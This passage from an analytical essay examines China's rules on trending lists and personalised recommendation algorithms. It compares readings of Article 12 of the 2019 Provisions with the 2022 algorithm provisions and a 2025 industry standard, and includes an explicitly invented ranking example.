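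On 22 September 2025, between the Weibo and Toutiao announcements, the CAC began a two-month campaign against content that stirs up hostile or pessimistic feeling. Creators who advocated "lying flat", or opting out of the race for success, then lost their accounts or videos on the video platforms Douyin and Bilibili. Administrators cited "content violations" without explaining them, according to Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* (2025). Article 11 would only have kept these creators out of prominent places.

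The regulator's case rests on the fact that people can buy places on trending lists, which look like a measure of public interest. Caixin Global put the price of a top-three place on Weibo's list at about 50,000 yuan ($7,066) in 2020. In *从公共镜像到算法商品* (2025), Wu Feng and Wang Bo argue that such lists turn users' scattered attention into an asset that companies can measure and trade, while opaque algorithms make manipulation hard to detect. They worry about damage to public trust and about the Party's control of the media. Zhuang likewise wrote that profit is behind many online problems and that they tend to return after a crackdown.

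Some users agree that the lists need cleaning up. Free Malaysia Today's *China imposes punishment on Xiaohongshu over content* (2025) reports that within minutes of the CAC announcing its action against Xiaohongshu, users of the app praised the regulator for targeting celebrity gossip. This evidence is anecdotal, as were the complaints about Weibo's relaunched list in 2018.

Banning undesirable topics is a poor remedy for the real problem of manufactured attention. Article 24 of the Provisions already forbids fake traffic and the manipulation of accounts, whatever the subject. Article 22 forbids interfering with how information appears for illegal gain. In the reported charges of September 2025, the CAC did not accuse any of the five platforms of selling places or faking traffic. Wu Feng and Wang Bo propose that platforms label paid entries and publish the price, which would tell users what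 someone had bought without requiring anyone to judge taste. They would also require licences for running the lists, which is a much heavier form of control.

The CAC does have one good answer, which is that organised fans can push a star up a ranking without paying anyone or using fake accounts, so rules against fraud may miss them. Star rankings were among the targets of the CAC's 2021 campaign against "fan circles", described in DigiChina's *Notice Concerning Further Strengthening Control Over the "Fan Circle" Mess* (2021). But a limit on coordinated voting would address this problem more directly than a ban that also catches trivia people are genuinely curious about.

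Platforms struggle in practice to know what to leave out. Gossip about an executive's alleged affair is plainly 绯闻, and under Article 11 Weibo must not let anyone hype it on the trending list. Yet Weibo lost its list for a week in June 2020, and users guessed that this was because it had suppressed such a story. The CAC never explained its reasons, so other platforms could not learn from the case what they should leave out.

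## What personalised recommendation systems must do

Article 12 of the 2019 Provisions covers personalised feeds and regulates the system that builds them. An algorithm puts together a separate feed for each user, so a platform's staff can't check these feeds entry by entry, as they can a trending list that looks much the same to everyone.

### Why officials objected to feeds ranked by engagement

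A recommendation algorithm uses a user's past behaviour to predict how likely they are to click on, like or keep watching each item, and puts the items with the highest predictions first. CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a translated Chinese article from 2022, compares this to expecting another six after throwing twenty in a row, because the die is probably loaded. According to the article, internet companies typically hold thousands or tens of thousands of facts about an ordinary user, from age and city to shopping history. Engineers can see how much weight a simple model gives each fact, but they often can't tell why a deep learning model, which passes the data through many layers of calculation, made a particular prediction.

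Ranking content by users' interests gives Party news a good position only if people click on it. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, dates the conflict over such ranking to December 2016, when ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming said in an interview that his news app Toutiao simply matched people with content that interested them, vulgar or not, and didn't need an editor-in-chief. That month People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, replied in an editorial that algorithms made editors-in-chief more necessary. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

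Sheehan acknowledges that Toutiao had problems, including deceptive medical advertisements and nearly pornographic content, but he thinks officials were mainly worried about control. When a newspaper or website featured a story, the Party could hold a person responsible for choosing it, and Toutiao had handed that choice to an algorithm.

In a 2018 commentary quoted in South China Morning Post's *China’s internet regulator orders online AI algorithms to promote ‘mainstream values’*, People's Daily blamed platforms' repeated failure to control false and vulgar content on their reliance on technology that accounted for users' interests and habits but not for the quality of the content. The failures continued even though one app company had assigned half its workforce to censorship. The newspaper also rejected the defence that technology is neutral, arguing that every line of code reflects a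 choice and "carries values".

At a Politburo study session on the merging of old and new media on 25 January 2019, Xi Jinping called for using mainstream values to steer algorithms (用主流价值导向驾驭"算法"), as China Observers' *How Xi Steers Algorithms for China’s Online Ecosystem* translates the phrase. He was discussing the use of artificial intelligence to gather, produce and distribute news. The CAC turned this political direction into a draft rule for platforms that September.

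### The three duties in Article 12

Article 12 applies when a platform uses personalised algorithms to push information to users. A page that shows everyone the same articles, newest first, is outside it, although Articles 10 and 11 still apply. Under the Chinese text, a platform that does personalise should:

1. set up a recommendation model that meets the requirements of Articles 10 and 11
2. have a working system for manual intervention (人工干预), so that staff can override what the algorithm would show
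3. have a working system that lets users make their own choices (用户自主选择)

The first duty requires platforms to build the rules on illegal and undesirable information into the recommendation model. A company that trains its model only to maximise clicks, and relies on reviewers to remove posts that break those rules afterwards, probably does not meet this duty.

The CAC left most of Article 12's terms undefined. Manual intervention could mean that an editor approves every item on the home screen, or that staff can override the system in an emergency but almost never do. User choice could mean an off switch, a menu of topics or a "not interested" button. Article 12 sets no acceptable error rate for the recommendation model, and it doesn't require platforms to explain their rankings or record when staff override them. A platform that violates Article 12 can face a summons and the later steps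 in Article 37.

### Does Article 12 make promotion compulsory?

The September 2019 draft was more direct. The South China Morning Post quoted it as saying that companies that push customised information "should build recommendation systems that promote mainstream values". CMS Law-Now's *China issues opinions to regulate educational application programs* (2019) likewise reported that platforms "shall design algorithms that recommend content of mainstream value". TechNode (2019) quoted another draft clause saying that platforms should manage recommendations through manual editing or algorithms to create a positive and healthy ecosystem.

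The final text of Article 12 does not mention mainstream values. The term appears only in the first paragraph of Article 11, which encourages platforms to act but does not require them to. This change from the draft may determine whether platforms have to promote any content.

On a broad reading, the reference to Article 11 covers the whole article, so a platform that personalises must do what other platforms are only encouraged to do. This reading has some support, since the CAC cited Article 11 as a whole here but cited only Article 11's second paragraph, which contains the ban, in Article 36, on penalties. The first paragraph of Article 11 also mentions improving "recommendation mechanisms", which would be odd to omit from a rule on recommendation models. The broad reading also fits the draft and Xi's speech.

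On a narrow reading, Article 12 applies only the ban to recommendation systems, because it refers to the "requirements" (要求) of Articles 10 and 11, and an encouragement is not a requirement. The broad reading would also have the strange result that a company could be punished for leaving Party news off its home screen if an algorithm chose the items, but not if editors did.

The narrow reading is better. The drafting history doesn't support the broad reading, because the CAC replaced an explicit duty with a cross-reference. The Legislation Law also limits what a department may add, which is another reason not to infer a duty from an ambiguous reference.

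English-language accounts often assume that recommendation systems must promote positive information. Sheehan writes that the 2019 Provisions required companies to use personalisation algorithms to "actively present" it, which is correct only on the broad reading. China Observers goes further and says that both platforms and producers are required to promote such content. This is wrong about producers, because Article 5 only encourages them to do so.

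### An invented example

Suppose a platform is ranking four items for one user, including a story about a celebrity scandal, a policy explainer and an illegal post. The numbers in this example are invented. Each item's score is the predicted chance that the user will open it. The scandal story scores highest and the explainer lowest. The platform then removes the illegal post, multiplies the scandal story's score by 0.2 and the explainer's by 3.

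| Item | Predicted score | Adjustment | New score | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity scandal | 0.30 | × 0.2 | 0.06 | 3 |
| Illegal post | 0.25 | Removed | None | None |
| Cooking video | 0.20 | None | 0.20 | 2 |
| Policy explainer | 0.08 | × 3 | 0.24 | 1 |

Finally, an editor pins a flood warning to the top. The warning goes above the explainer whatever its predicted score, and the other three items move down one place.

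The Provisions don't specify any weights, including 0.2 and 3, or require platforms to use multipliers. A platform must, however, keep the illegal post out. Reducing the scandal's score is a reasonable way to "resist" undesirable information far down a feed, but it isn't enough on the first screen of the home page, which is a key position. The scandal would still appear there in fourth place, so the platform would have to remove it from that screen.

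On the narrow reading of Article 12, the platform does not have to triple the explainer's score. Without the boost, the cooking video would outrank the explainer, 0.20 to 0.08, and the platform would have broken no rule in the 2019 Provisions. Even the broad reading does not establish how large the boost must be. Any multiplier above 2.5 puts the explainer ahead of the cooking video, but a smaller boost would still promote the explainer.

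The example also assumes that the software has sorted the items correctly. If it misclassified a careful report on an official's misconduct as a hyped scandal, it would cut the report's score by four-fifths, even though no one had decided to suppress it. Manual intervention could correct the error if someone noticed it.

### Editors and algorithms at news companies

The best evidence on how companies combined the two comes from a study for Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, published by Columbia Journalism Review. Emilie Xie, Qiguang Yang and Sun Yu interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations between September 2019 and August 2020. They sought senior editors and managers at state media, commercial outlets and news aggregators, and also spoke to independent publishers and outside experts. The interviews lasted one to two hours, and the researchers went back to those interviewed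 before the pandemic to ask what had changed.

Commercial pressure discouraged manual intervention. A manager at one aggregator said that staff rarely intervened because traffic fell when they did. The exception was politically important articles, which all news apps, including Toutiao, pinned to the top. The researchers treat this as a government requirement. Digital outlets and aggregators also labelled content from Party and other large traditional media so that they could prioritise it.

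The CAC sent companies notices about words to avoid, stories to play down and items not to recommend, often without warning. The researchers were told that ByteDance employed 15,000 censors.

Some interviewees had their own reasons for wanting editors involved. One team leader at an aggregator recalled being disappointed that the algorithm had pushed only vulgar content, without "a single serious piece of news". During the worst months of the pandemic, companies cut back on personalisation and gave priority to news about the virus. The same team leader explained that everyone cares about an epidemic, so it isn't a personal interest.

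News apps therefore already had to promote some political content in practice, although Article 11 of the Provisions only encouraged it. But the study doesn't show that Article 12 caused this. The interviews began before the CAC had issued the final text, and the researchers recorded what people said about their systems without testing what users saw. Anonymity probably made the interviewees more candid, but it also makes their accounts hard to check. The study covers news, so it is weak evidence of how an online shop or a game would apply the same article.

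### Earlier rules on personalisation

Article 12 was an early Chinese rule on personalisation, but Article 18 of the E-Commerce Law preceded it. Since 1 January 2019, a business that tailors search results for goods or services to a consumer's interests and habits has also had to offer results that don't target personal characteristics.

In May 2019 the CAC released draft data security measures, translated in New America's *China's New Draft 'Data Security Management Measures'* (2019). The draft would have required companies to label news and advertising they targeted at users with algorithms, and to let users stop receiving it.

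Both texts protect users from unwanted targeting. Article 12 also tied recommendation models to the official classes of content, and it applied to every kind of platform. Sheehan describes the 2019 Provisions, together with the previous month's rules on audio and video services, as the CAC's first attempt to regulate recommendation algorithms and deepfakes formally, which is fair as a description of the CAC's own work. The article that CSIS translated describes the 2022 algorithm provisions as, to its author's knowledge, the first law in the world to place specific limits on algorithmic recommendation, but Article 18 and Article 12 both came earlier.

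The CAC was also working on technical detail, and in early 2019 it asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose members include companies and universities, to set up a committee on AI and online content. According to Sheehan, the committee drafted an industry pledge that included respect for users' right to choose. By 2020 the alliance was offering to certify "trustworthy" recommendation systems for news. Certification gave companies an idea of what regulators might want next, but it did not give them full legal protection.

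### The 2022 algorithm provisions

The CAC and three other departments issued the 2022 algorithm provisions on 31 December 2021. They cover more than personalised feeds. In the translation by Toner and colleagues, Article 2 also includes algorithms that generate content, rank it, filter searches or dispatch workers. They repeat the duties on manual intervention and user choice in almost the same words as the 2019 text, and add several others:

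| Subject | 2019 Provisions | 2022 algorithm provisions | Penalty clause for the 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream content in key positions | Encouraged (Article 11) | Should show it (Article 11) | Article 32 |
| Manual intervention | Should provide for it (Article 12) | Should provide for it (Article 11) | Article 32 |
| Turning off personalisation | Only a general duty on user choice (Article 12) | Should offer an off switch or a version that doesn't target the individual (Article 17) | Article 31 |
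| User tags, the labels a platform attaches to a person | No specific rule | Must not use illegal or undesirable keywords as interests (Article 10); should let users choose or delete tags (Article 17) | Article 31 |
| Registering algorithms | No rule | Should register within 10 working days if the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people (Article 24) | Article 31 |

The new Article 11 settles the dispute over promotion by requiring services that use recommendation algorithms to show some mainstream content. The platform in the invented example would now have to include some on its home screen, though still with no set share or weight.

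The rule on tags applies at an earlier stage. The scandal scored 0.30 because the platform had learned that this user opens such stories. If "affairs" counts as an undesirable keyword, the platform must not record it as an interest and recommend stories on that basis, so the scandal should not get such a high score.

Article 12 of the 2022 provisions encourages but does not require platforms to remove duplicate content and spread similar items out. It doesn't mention lowering the weight of disfavoured content, though the English version seems to endorse this because it translates 去重, which means removing duplicates, as "content de-weighting".

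The duty to intervene is in some tension with Article 14, which forbids companies to use algorithms to block information, recommend it excessively or manipulate trending lists in order to influence public opinion or evade supervision. A platform that moves a government story up a list is also trying to influence opinion. The CAC evidently doesn't mean to forbid that, but the text gives no criteria for distinguishing permitted intervention from manipulation.

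Article 31 sets the penalties for breaching the rules on the off switch, user tags and registration. Where no higher legislation sets a penalty, regulators can issue a warning or public criticism and order a correction. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Breaches of the Article 11 duty to show mainstream content fall under Article 32, under which regulators apply other laws, regulations and departmental rules.

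The 2019 Provisions are one such departmental rule, but they penalise a failure to promote mainstream content only if Article 12 is read broadly. If the narrow reading is right, the CAC made promotion compulsory in 2022, but neither set of provisions contains a clear penalty for failing to do it. Rules for particular sectors, such as news, may contain one.

Users gained more definite rights. An article translated by CSIS reports that the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the shopping app Taobao added switches to turn off personalisation. But its author, an IT professional, still took a fair amount of time to find the switch in several major apps, even when looking for it. The article suggests requiring platforms to ask permission before they personalise anything. Turning off personalisation has a limited effect, however prominent the switch, because users will still see the mainstream content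 that Article 11 requires in key positions.

### The 2024 campaign and the 2025 standard

On 24 November 2024 the CAC and three other departments announced a campaign, running until 14 February 2025, against common problems with platform algorithms. Platforms had to inspect their own systems before regulators checked them. The targets included feeds that trap people in narrow interests or encourage addiction, manipulated trending lists, unfair price differences between customers, and algorithms that put pressure on delivery workers.

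A year later, an industry standard, the Internet Society of China's *Management Specification for Recommendation Algorithms of Internet Platform Enterprises* (T/ISC 0091-2025), filled in some of the detail missing from Article 12. It took effect on 24 December 2025. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, drafted it with companies including Kuaishou and Alibaba. It is a group standard, which companies adopt voluntarily, so its "should" (应) doesn't have the force of the same word in a regulation. It uses 宜 ("it is advisable to") for weaker recommendations.

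Under the standard, platforms should provide a convenient off switch, let people select their interest tags and put a "not interested" option on individual items. The standard also advises letting users adjust how strongly the system recommends each type of content. A user who likes cooking videos could then ask for fewer of them without turning off personalisation.

The standard also gives some detail on how manual intervention should work. Companies should have reviewers recheck recommended items by hand. Social media and search platforms should have staff check their trending lists, and should make reported entries less prominent once they have confirmed a problem. Kuaishou helped write the standard in the same year that the CAC penalised the company over its own trending list.

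Under the heading of mainstream values, the standard states that platforms should identify "high-quality, compliant" content, recommend it more strongly and limit vulgar, poor-quality and illegal material. A good cooking video could qualify as easily as a policy explainer. The standard proposes measuring the range of content a system covers, how well its recommendations match users' interests and how satisfied users are, but not how much mainstream content they see.
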